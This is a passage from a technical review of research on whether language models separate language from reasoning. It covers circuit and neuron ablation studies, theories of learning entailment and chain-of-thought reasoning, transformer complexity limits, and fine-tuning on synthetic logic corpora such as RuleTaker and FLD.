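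Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits for different tasks, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.15 between two linguistic tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a linguistic and a functional one. On this measure, the models have no single language network like the brain's. Posing reasoning problems in English does not fully explain why language and reasoning overlap at all, because sums written in symbols overlapped with the linguistic tasks about as much.

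A division between linguistic and functional tasks appeared when the researchers ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between linguistic tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups, depending on which group supplied the circuit. When the researchers clustered the tasks by these results, the five linguistic tasks formed their own group. The division was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole nodes or single units instead of edges.

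The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally, whereas faithfulness depends mostly on the important ones. Two circuits might share only a few edges, but those few could have most of the effect on performance. Even so, a faithfulness of 0.11 is low, since it means that a typical linguistic circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another linguistic task.

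The choice of linguistic tasks may have made language processing look more fragmented than it is, since knowing that roses are flowers is quite different from choosing "are" over "is". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement relied on the same units. A shared grammar component may therefore exist even if it doesn't handle everything that Mahowald and colleagues call formal competence.

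### Forty-six tasks in larger models

In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues reported a much sharper separation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. The group included Evelina Fedorenko, one of the researchers behind the original distinction. They applied attribution patching to MLP neurons in six instruction-tuned models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

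Average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. The researchers then ablated the neurons found with one task and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the second task was in the same domain and 2.5 points when it was in a different domain. The table gives the results for each domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
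|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference in accuracy losses for social reasoning was not statistically significant. All the others were.

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, so most of the top neurons differ from task to task even within a domain. An overlap of 3.0% means that tasks in different domains share about 6%, far more than the 0.1% that two random sets would share. The four domains therefore use only partly separate sets of neurons.

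The low losses in other domains are partly a result of the method. To ablate grammar neurons during an addition problem, Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' values with those from a slightly different addition problem. The two problems have the same grammar, so the values would hardly change even if the model needed those neurons to read the question.

Setting neurons to zero or to their average value avoids this problem, and the researchers tried both on Qwen2.5-32B. Disabling the model's language neurons lowered its scores by 6.2 to 8.5 points on other language tasks but by only 0.6 to 0.7 points on non-language tasks, so the separation remained. However, the losses within domains were much smaller than in the main experiment. For formal reasoning they were 6.2 to 8.0 points, compared with 32.9 when the replacement values came from the altered prompt and pushed the model towards the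 wrong answer.

In one demonstration, Han and colleagues zeroed a larger set of neurons and asked the model how heat ages a rubber band. The model gave correct physics in faulty English when its language neurons were zeroed, and fluent English with the physics wrong when its physical reasoning neurons were zeroed instead. This is a single example, but it resembles the contrast between people with aphasia and people who speak well but reason badly.

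Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary and wording, which alone might cause them to share neurons. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, the best grouping by meaning scored 0.39, while grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78.

The experiment provides less evidence about logic than about arithmetic and code. Only four of the 46 tasks test logic, and in three of those the minimal pair changes "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" without changing the premises or what follows from them. Neurons that compute the conclusion could have the same activations for both prompts, so the experiment could miss them. Neurons that turn the conclusion into the requested answer would score highly. Only the fourth task, which uses syllogisms in English, changes the inference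 itself. From "All chefs are doctors" and "Some writers are not doctors", it follows that some writers are not chefs, but not that none of them are.

The similarity to the brain is also less exact for logic. Han and colleagues group logic with arithmetic because they attribute both to the brain's multiple demand network, but Kean and colleagues' results for syllogisms do not support attributing logic to that network.

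### Why the two sets of results differ

Han and colleagues found a clear separation in their models, while Hanna and colleagues found one only when they tested what circuits could do. Much of this difference may come from how much of each model they counted. Han and colleagues' main result concerns the top 0.1% of neurons. When they included the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for edges. The two studies count different things, so the match may be a coincidence. But both results would be expected if a small group of specialised neurons works with many others that serve every kind of task. Some narrowing of the gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap must also occur because larger sets drawn from the same model overlap more.

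The two studies also examined different parts of the model. The edges in Hanna and colleagues' main analysis connect whole components, and a single MLP contains tens of thousands of neurons. Every circuit they found included every MLP, but this analysis could not detect separate groups of neurons within an MLP. Their finer analysis used each component's output values rather than the neurons inside it, so it did not repeat Han and colleagues' measurement either.

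The later study's tasks also favoured a clearer result. Five of its eight language tasks test agreement, and three of these are variations on matching "this" or "these" to a noun. Nine of its formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic. High overlap among such similar tasks is unsurprising. Hanna and colleagues' functional tasks were more varied, ranging from questions about capital cities to questions about the contents of boxes, and the brain uses more than one network for them.

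The later models were also larger and better at reasoning, and had training beyond text prediction. Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a text-only model with 124 million parameters. It got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 25%. It usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts. Its neurons showed a coarse split between language and everything else, but no separation among the three kinds of reasoning.

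Han and colleagues conclude that the finer separation depends on a model's ability to do the tasks, and that their test materials did not create it. The comparison with GPT-2 supports the point about the materials, but GPT-2 differs from the other models in size, ability and later training, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the separation. Attribution patching also has little to measure when a model gives the same answer to both prompts.

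### Arithmetic and foreign languages

Other studies have compared a model's internal states instead of looking for the neurons behind its answers. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell whether Gemma-2-9B had just read ordinary text or an equation. The classifier was always right at every layer after the first, which converts tokens into numbers. This was true even when the equations were written in words, such as "three times one minus two equals?"

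This perfect result is weak evidence for separate abilities, because the classifier could also distinguish equations in digits from equations in words. That distinction doesn't show that the model has two kinds of arithmetic, and Han and colleagues found that solving arithmetic problems in different formats involves many of the same neurons. The classifier also grouped every school mathematics problem with the language prompts, although solving these problems requires arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues did not change any activations, and they say that interventions that damage only fluency or only reasoning would provide stronger evidence.

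In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) intervened on models' internal states. They averaged a model's states over prompts in each of 11 languages and used the differences between the averages to find directions that distinguish the languages. While the model solved problems, they subtracted these directions from its states in the middle layers and restored them in higher layers. On school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models they tested.

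The intervention needs no training, yet it raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy on mathematics problems from 55.8% to 59.0%, close to the 60.3% achieved with reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues removed these directions in the upper layers, the models often failed to answer in the language of the question.

The experiment is good evidence that a method of solving problems can be partly independent of the particular language. This is a weaker claim than the one sometimes drawn from it, that reasoning is separate from language altogether. "Language-specific" here refers to whatever distinguishes Thai from French, not to grammar in general. After the subtraction, the states for other languages moved closer to those for English, and models were more likely to reply in English. The gains may simply come from models handling a Thai problem more like an English one.

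### Separation as a remedy for weak reasoning

The studies of circuits and neurons are relevant to Mahowald and colleagues' proposal for modular models. If ordinary models separate language from reasoning without being designed to, a lack of separation cannot explain why they reason badly. Hanna and colleagues noted that separation alone would then not be enough to fix the problem.

The results for the six models in the later study don't support one possible defense of the proposal, that the separation in current models is incomplete and a sharper one would help. OLMo-2-32B had the sharpest separation, measured by both neuron overlap and the effects of ablation, but it reached the required accuracy on the fewest tasks, 35 of 46. Qwen2.5-72B reached it on all 46 with a less sharp separation. Six models that differ in size and training are too few to settle the question, and the researchers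 measured each model's separation only on the tasks it could do.

A more direct test is to build the separation into a model. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues did this in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (ICLR 2026) by encouraging the experts in a mixture-of-experts model to specialise as brain networks do. According to Han and colleagues, this preserved the models' reasoning performance and made them easier to interpret and steer. This is especially useful for switching off or adjusting one ability. But preserving performance is not the same as improving it, so the result gives no reason to blame weak reasoning on a lack of separation.

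Han and colleagues suggest that separation arises because it prevents interference. If the same neurons handled grammar and physics, a training update that improved one could damage the other. The brain may also save energy by using few neurons at a time, but training doesn't penalise a model for using many, so saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation. The separation in models is some evidence that language and reasoning are separate in people because of the demands of the tasks and not an accident of evolution, although models also learn from text written by people with specialised brains.

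It is less clear whether training on text alone produces this separation. Han and colleagues attribute it to next-token prediction, but all six of their main models were also instruction-tuned. They defend this choice by citing evidence that such tuning leaves most circuits intact. If that also holds for reasoning, prediction alone had already produced components for arithmetic, code and perhaps logic, and the models had learned more from text than the human language network does. Hanna and colleagues also found a separation in base models, but it was weaker, and their only test of formal reasoning was choosing a later year. Running the larger set of tasks on the base versions of Han and colleagues' six models would show how much of the separation existed before instruction tuning.

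## Does the limit lie in the text, the objective or the network?

A model trained only on text could reason badly because the text contains too little information about what follows from what, because next-token prediction doesn't lead the network to use that information, or because the network can't carry out the computation, however it is trained. Theorists have studied all three possibilities, and none of their results shows that logic is impossible to learn from text. But how well a model can learn it depends heavily on whether the text and the model's output include the intermediate steps.

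### Entailment in the text

One sentence entails another if the second follows validly from the first. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round. Text seldom labels such pairs. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) sets out to prove that a perfect model could still detect them from sentence probabilities, if the text came from writers of a certain kind.

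These writers state only what they believe, and they weigh how much a sentence would tell the reader against the effort of writing it. The paper calls them Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. In a situation w, the probability that such a writer produces a text z is proportional to

exp(α·I(z; w) − c(z)),

where I is the information that z gives the reader about w, c is the cost of writing z, and α is the weight the writer puts on being informative. A sentence that readers could already infer gives them no information, so these writers rarely add one.

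If x entails y, then

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where xy means x followed by y, and $ marks the end of the text. The left side measures how likely a writer is to add y after x, compared with stopping there. The right side measures the same thing for repeating y straight after y. An immediate repetition tells the reader nothing new, so equal ratios suggest that adding y after x is just as pointless.

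The table applies the test to the two sentences about cats, using invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Next sentence | Chance of that sentence | Chance of stopping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have two cats. | I have a cat. | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| I have a cat. | I have a cat. | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| I have a cat. | I have two cats. | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| I have two cats. | I have two cats. | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

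The first two ratios are equal, as expected if "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". The last two differ by a factor of 40, because some people who have said they have a cat can usefully add that they have two. "I have a cat" therefore does not entail "I have two cats".

But equal ratios don't always mean entailment. If y nearly contradicts x, few people who have written x could add y, but those few would tell the reader a great deal by doing so. These two effects can cancel out, leaving the ratios equal. The researchers later acknowledged such false positives in an erratum, so the test can rule out entailment but not quite prove it.

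The test also needs a lot of data. Merrill and colleagues estimated that a model that simply counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ of them for the test to work on four-word sentences, roughly the number in GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences it would need about 10¹⁷, because each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21. A neural network generalises from similar sentences and may need far less. But the test uses the probability that a sentence appears twice in a row, which happens so rarely that a bad estimate barely affects the loss. The researchers therefore doubted in 2022 that the test would work on existing neural models.

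### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on four families of base models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and on two families with further training. On four large collections of sentence pairs, the scores separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, but entailed sentences tended to be more likely than others, the opposite of what was predicted.

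The researchers looked for an explanation in ordinary text and found that people quite often write sentences that follow from what they have already written. Sentences that followed from the previous five made up at least 0.24% of a Wikipedia sample and 1.88% of a news sample. The researchers roughly estimated that writers who avoided redundancy would produce them less than 0.005% of the time. About 44% of these sentences repeated something, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, an article about the extinct animal Glaucosaurus gives reasons for ruling out one group of animals, then concludes that Glaucosaurus very likely belongs to another.

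Writers sometimes state conclusions that readers could infer, although the theory predicts that they won't. This helps a model learn logic, because text then includes some complete arguments, from which the model can learn to continue from premises to conclusion. If writers always left such conclusions out, a model could learn about entailment only from what was missing.

The reversal did not apply to every kind of inference. For "and" and "or", the original version of the test worked better. For example, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but people hardly ever write the second sentence after the first. A model that took a sentence's likelihood of coming next as a sign that it follows logically would therefore often make mistakes with "or", one of the basic words of logic.

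On the four large collections, models that predicted text better also separated the pairs better. Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, improved during training, with a sharp rise after about 1 billion tokens. Next-token prediction evidently teaches a model something about entailment. But many of the pairs test everyday inferences that depend on knowledge as well as logic, and few need a long argument. Merrill and colleagues calculated the scores from the models' probabilities, without asking the models whether one statement followed from the other. A model may have this information and still not use it when asked.

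### Steps between facts that never appear together

Most documents cover a few closely related facts. An encyclopedia's article on France names the capital, and its article on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps neither mentions "the climate of France's capital". Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that a chain of thought helps because training text is local in this way. If A affects C only through B, then

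P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B.

A model that has often seen A with B, and B with C, can connect A with C even if it has never seen them together.

The researchers prove that this works for a chain of variables when the model sees only neighbouring pairs. The next-token loss doesn't depend on the model's predictions about pairs that never occur together, so something else has to determine those predictions. In the proof, an extra term in the loss pulls every prediction towards a uniform guess. Predictions about neighbours end up between the truth and that guess, while direct predictions about distant pairs equal the guess.

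Suppose that A, B and C are each either true or false. B is true 90% of the time when A is true. C is true 90% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when B is false. The correct probability of C given A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the extra term moves each learned probability a tenth of the way towards 0.5, a model that goes through B gives about 0.76, whereas a model that answers directly gives 0.5.

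To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues trained small neural networks, similar in design to GPT-2, on artificial text. The text came from ten Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence one another. Each diagram had 100 variables, and the text gave their values, 0 or 1, in lines such as "X42=1". A training sample covered only variables close together in the diagram, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. Training used ordinary next-token prediction on about 920 million tokens.

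The researchers then gave a model the value of one variable in a withheld pair and measured how well it predicted the other. Its predictions were significantly more accurate when it first wrote values for other variables. It chose these variables itself, and about 70% of the time they accounted for all of the influence between the pair. Making it write irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit did not come merely from having more tokens.

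Two control experiments support the explanation. When each sample covered nearly all the variables, intermediate steps made little difference. When the samples grouped variables that were not closely related, the model learned too few reliable links to chain together usefully. Local samples also made learning faster. With intermediate steps, the model trained on them became accurate after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on nearly complete samples, with no pairs withheld, needed over three times as much training to answer directly with the same accuracy.

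In this experiment, the ordinary training objective was enough for a network to learn to produce useful steps. But the researchers chose diagrams with strong links, and the training text already consisted of lists of related variables. On the web, an answer often comes straight after its question, so training on web text does less to teach a model to write steps first. The experiment also tested probability estimates rather than deduction, although a chain of if-then statements has a similar structure.

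### Learning from whole chains and from answers

Written steps may also reduce the number of examples a model needs. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies this using an unknown rule that takes a text and produces the next token. Applying the rule T times produces a chain, and the last token is the answer. One learner sees complete chains, another sees only questions and answers, and both then have to answer new questions.

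A complete chain is much more informative because each of its T tokens is a separate example of the rule. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) that the number of complete chains a learner needs does not depend on their length. Joshi and colleagues had shown only that it grows no faster than the logarithm of the length. With answers alone, the number of examples needed may stay constant, grow in proportion to T or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the kind of rule.

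In one of the worst cases, each possible rule outputs a different secret sequence of bits. A chain of 1,000 tokens can reveal 1,000 bits of the sequence, while the final answer reveals only one. The number of examples needed to learn from answers alone is therefore proportional to the chain's length.

The theorem about complete chains requires the set of possible rules to have a finite VC dimension, which is a measure of how varied the rules are. It is the largest number of texts for which the rules can produce every combination of next tokens, here 0 or 1. The proof also covers the stricter standard that *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) adopts, which counts one wrong token anywhere in the chain as a failure.

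*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves an upper limit on how many more examples a learner needs when it sees only answers instead of complete chains. If n complete chains are enough to reach an error rate of ε/24, then (40T/ε) × (n + 1) answers are enough to reach ε. For chains of 100 tokens and an error rate of 10%, that is 40,000 answers for every chain, plus another 40,000. The proof relies on a learner that tries every possible chain for every example. There are so many combinations that no computer could do this for more than a few short chains.

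A neural network can fail to learn a task even when its training data contain enough information to solve it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers a task in which the answer depends on whether a hidden selection of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. When the selection includes a fixed share of the bits, an iterative learner that sees only answers cannot do usefully better than guessing, even with a number of examples polynomial in the length of the input. A transformer learns the task when supervision on intermediate results is introduced in stages. A program could find the hidden selection without those intermediate results by solving linear equations, so the obstacle is the step-by-step way neural networks adjust their parameters, not a lack of information in the answers.

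These results suggest that the limit lies more in the text than in the loss. A language model learns from every page with the same next-token loss, but a page with a full worked solution provides a complete chain, while a page with only the question and answer does not. This fits Morishita and colleagues' view that models reason poorly because people seldom write out rigorous arguments. However, the theorems assume that every chain follows the same rule without mistakes and that each question has a single right answer. Web pages contain errors, skipped steps and many ways of reaching the same conclusion, so we cannot use the theorems to work out how many worked solutions a real model needs.

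### One pass through the network

A transformer runs through a fixed number of layers once for each token it produces. A longer problem gives each layer more to compute in parallel but doesn't add layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that in one pass a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have at most about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, which is more restrictive for very long inputs. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

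The class P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in P. Most theorists believe that P is much larger, but nobody had proved that the two classes differ when *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveyed the field in August.

Entailment from if-then rules is one of the hardest problems in P. It is complete for P, which means that any other problem in P can be translated into it cheaply. If TC⁰ and P differ, no transformer can solve it in one pass for inputs of every length. Here is a small case, in which A and B are known to be true:

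1. If A and B, then C.
2. If C, then D.
3. If B and D, then E.
4. If E and F, then G.

We can find out whether E follows by starting with a list containing A and B. Rule 1 adds C, rule 2 then adds D, and rule 3 then adds E, so E follows. Rule 4 also needs F, which no rule provides, so G does not follow. Each new conclusion depends on the one before it. With 1,000 rules there could be 1,000 such rounds, and a network that used one layer per round would run out of layers.

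Shortcuts exist for rules with a single condition. "If A then B" and "if B then C" combine into "if A then C", and each round of combining all such pairs doubles the number of links covered, so ten rounds are enough for a chain of 1,024 links. Rules with two conditions do not combine as easily, and because the general problem is complete for P, most theorists doubt that a comparable shortcut exists. Even single-condition chains need more rounds as they get longer, so a transformer probably can't handle every length in one pass.

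### What written steps add

A model that writes a token and then reads it back gets another pass through its layers. In the example, it could write C, then D, then E, and each time it would only have to find a rule whose conditions were already on the list. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this helps.

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | Problems a transformer can solve | Example |
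|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether most votes in a list are "yes" |
| About log n | At most those that need very little memory | No known reasoning problem that benefits |
| About n | Some thought to be outside TC⁰ | Following a ball under five shuffled cups |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly those in P | Entailment from if-then rules |

The proof for the last row makes a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to find its position, then finds the last token that records a symbol written there. The construction needs small changes to the standard design, including a different form of normalisation, the rescaling of numbers between layers. Merrill and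 Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take too much computation to be practical.

Some logical problems are probably outside P, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from arbitrary statements built with "and", "or" and "not". If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, no transformer could solve every case with a polynomial number of written steps. The same limit applies to solvers, which can take an impractically long time on the hardest cases.

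### What training finds

The limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass apply to every transformer, including reasoning models. They can explain why a base model reasons worse than a reasoning model of the same design only if the base model writes fewer useful steps. They cannot explain mistakes on syllogisms, because a small network could in principle store the right answer for each of the 256 forms.

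The theorems are about exact solutions for inputs of unlimited length, so a fixed-depth network may still solve every case that people actually give it. This means they can't be used to predict how large a logic puzzle must be before a particular model starts to fail. The advantage of reasoning models on large puzzles fits the theory, but better training could also explain it.

The positive results prove that some setting of the parameters would work, but not that training will find it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which the model must follow a chain of links to its end. No transformer of fixed depth can always do this in one step, but a transformer with a single layer can do it by writing the links down. It can also score well by other methods, some of which take many unnecessary steps, and the training data affect which method it learns.

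Limits in the text, the objective and the network can also combine. Suppose a web page lists forty rules and then a conclusion the author worked out from them on paper. To predict that conclusion reliably, a model may need to do the whole deduction in one pass, which its layers may be unable to do. Minimizing the loss then favors the best guess the model can make, which may be a conclusion that sounds familiar. If the author had included the intermediate steps, the same network could have learned each one separately with the same loss.

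## Does fine-tuning on worked deductions teach logic or surface patterns?

Fine-tuning a model on program-generated logic problems usually raises its score on similar problems. The model may have learned to apply rules of inference, or it may have learned features of the problems that correlate with the right answer. Early models trained only on questions and answers relied partly on such features. Models trained to write out the steps have improved on a wider range of tests, though much less on one set of human-written problems.

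### How a program writes a logic problem

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, describe a generator called FLD, short for Formal Logic Deduction. It starts by building a proof from randomly chosen rules of inference. Suppose it picks modus ponens and uses it to get R from "P and Q" and "if P and Q, then R". It can then extend the proof backwards by choosing a rule that supplies one of those premises. The proof might now have two steps:

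1. From the separate premises P and Q, infer the single statement "P and Q".
2. From "P and Q" and "if P and Q, then R", infer R.

The program next adds distractors, which are premises that resemble the real ones but don't help. For example, a distractor for "if P and Q, then R" might be "if P and R, then Q". Finally, the program puts the formulas into English, using several templates for each kind of formula, such as "If P, then Q" and "P leads to Q", and replacing the letters with random statements.

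| Formula | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| P | Premise | The kettle sings. |
| Q | Premise | The bishop is square. |
| If P and Q, then R | Premise | If the kettle sings and the bishop is square, the lamp melts. |
| If P and R, then Q | Distractor | When the kettle sings and the lamp melts, the bishop is square. |
| R | Hypothesis | The lamp melts. |

The finished example contains the premises and distractor in one list, the hypothesis, the two steps in words and the answer "proved". To make an example with the answer "disproved", the program changes the hypothesis to "The lamp does not melt". For "unknown", it removes something the proof needs, such as "The bishop is square". The distractor can then mislead, because it would restore the missing premise only for someone who already knew that the lamp melts. General knowledge doesn't help, because the premises link things that have no known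 connection in the real world.

FLD uses a small set of basic rules because chains of them can reproduce every valid inference in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". This follows from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1930. A model that had mastered the basic rules and could chain them without limit would need no others. But the theorem doesn't show that a network trained on short chains will learn to build long ones.

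### RuleTaker

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson had tried a simpler version of this idea in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). Their program randomly generated up to 16 facts and nine rules, such as "All rough people are green", and then worked out what followed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model that had learned from text by filling in hidden words, and called the result RuleTaker. RuleTaker answered "true" or "false" without writing any steps.

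Clark and colleagues counted a statement as false if the facts and rules did not prove it. Under this convention, Sileo's premises "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is rich" would make "Mary is happy" false instead of undetermined. RuleTaker therefore learned something slightly different from validity. FLD's third answer, "unknown", avoids this problem.

RuleTaker correctly answered at least 99% of new problems from the generator that produced its training data. A version trained on questions that needed up to three steps also got 97.6% of five-step questions right, which would be hard to do by memorising. But a version trained on questions that needed up to two steps got only 37.2% of the five-step questions right.

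The researchers also deleted single sentences from problems that had a proof. If the proof depended on the deleted sentence, the answer should have changed from true to false. RuleTaker changed its answer in 81% of these cases. In the rest, it still called the statement true, an error a theorem prover would never make.

Results were mixed on problems from other sources. The version trained on problems with the most reasoning steps answered nearly every question in a well-known puzzle about birds, but scored 76.7% on the largest of four sets of rules about electrical circuits. A version trained only on one-step problems scored 97.5% on that set. Nearly all the failures involved a kind of question that was very rare in training. When people rewrote the synthetic sentences in freer English ("Alan is on the young side, but rough"), accuracy fell to 66.6%, where guessing would give 50%. It rose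 to 98.8% when the training data included rewritten problems.

### The same problems, sampled differently

Clark and colleagues left open whether RuleTaker was really reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated this question in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using very simple problems. Each problem had facts ("Alice is tender"), if-then rules with one to three conditions, and a statement to mark as provable or not. The answer never took more than six steps.

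Their model was BERT, a 12-layer relative of RoBERTa. Before training it, they worked out by hand a set of parameters that made BERT solve every such problem. The first layer processes the text, and each later layer applies all the rules once. This version can handle proofs of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT failed on six-step proofs, the network's size could not be the reason.

Zhang and colleagues then generated problems in two ways. In the rule-first method, the program picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. In the answer-first method, it decided at random which statements would be true and then picked facts and rules that agreed. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but in different proportions. Each method supplied 560,000 examples, which they split between training and testing. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

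| Trained on | Tested on | Two steps | Four steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The way problems are chosen doesn't change what follows from their premises, so a model that had learned the rules should have done equally well on both sets. Training on a mixture of the two brought accuracy back above 95%. But when the researchers adjusted the answer-first method so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

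### Cues that come with the logic

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to statistical cues that BERT had learned. The simplest is the number of rules in a problem. In rule-first problems, the statement was provable about half the time when there were 38 rules and 92.7% of the time when there were 80. A model can therefore do well on problems with many rules by counting the rules and answering "true".

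Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements tend to be provable more often when there are more rules. Almost any collection of such problems will have this pattern, even from a carefully built generator, unless someone deliberately removes it. The number of facts is a cue for the same reason. Longer rules make statements less likely to be provable, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

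To test whether BERT was using the number of rules as a cue, the researchers made a balanced set in which problems with up to 80 rules were equally likely to be provable or not. The original BERT's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this set, so it had been using the cue. A BERT trained on the balanced set got 68.1% of the six-step answer-first problems right, up from 57.3% before, so most of the failure remained.

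Removing several cues at once soon requires discarding most of the generated problems. Of the rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are provable. The share rises to 97.5% if the rules also have a certain average length, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. Only nine in 1,000 problems of this last kind are unprovable, so a set with equal numbers of provable and unprovable problems can keep just 18 of the 1,000. The generator therefore has to produce over 55 times as many problems as the set keeps, and removing further cues would raise this number again. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues is infeasible.

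That conclusion depends on their method of generating problems at random and throwing most of them away. A program could instead write problems in pairs, one provable and one not, that differ by a single word in one rule. Both problems in a pair would have the same number of facts and the same number and lengths of rules, so none of these would hint at the answer. Subtler cues might remain, but this would remove every cue the researchers measured.

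The argument also applies mainly to models that give only an answer. Such a model has one word to predict, and it can reach a fairly low loss by counting the rules in the problem. A model that writes out the proof must also predict which premises to combine at each step, and the number of rules helps little with that. BERT and RuleTaker had no worked deductions to learn from, so their failures are weaker evidence about training on worked deductions than people sometimes assume.

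### Better-designed corpora

In 2023, Morishita and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a text-trained model from Google, on the proofs as well as the answers, so that it learned to write proofs one step at a time. It then did better than models without this training, both on other synthetic problems and on EntailmentBank, a collection of human-written science explanations. The researchers also compared versions of the corpus that each stressed one aspect of deduction, and found that synthetic proofs helped with many aspects but were not enough for some.

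GPT-4 solved only about half of the FLD problems, and it often failed to follow the steps it had written. Reasoning models have since done much better. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 got about 77% of a later set of FLD problems right.

For their larger corpus of 2024, Morishita and colleagues set out four design principles:

1. The facts should be unfamiliar, so that the model has to reason from them instead of recalling the answer.
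2. Some problems should lack the premises needed for a proof, so that the model learns when not to draw a conclusion.
3. The rules and the lengths of proofs should vary. The corpus adds common derived rules to the basic ones, because proofs that use only basic rules can become very long.
4. The same logical statement should appear in many different wordings.

The researchers fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Scores rose by up to 30 points on tests of logic, by up to 10 points on mathematics and coding, and by 5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks. These are the largest gains among many tests, so the typical gain was smaller. The full corpus worked better than versions that each left out one of its principles.

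The gains in mathematics and coding are the most interesting, because the corpus contains neither. They might come from better logic, from practice at writing careful steps of any kind, or from practice at stopping when nothing more follows from the premises. The researchers also trained the same kind of model on PARARULE-Plus, another set of synthetic deductions, which extends a paraphrased version of RuleTaker's problems to longer chains. That model barely improved, so practice on logic problems was not enough by itself, and the design of the problems mattered.

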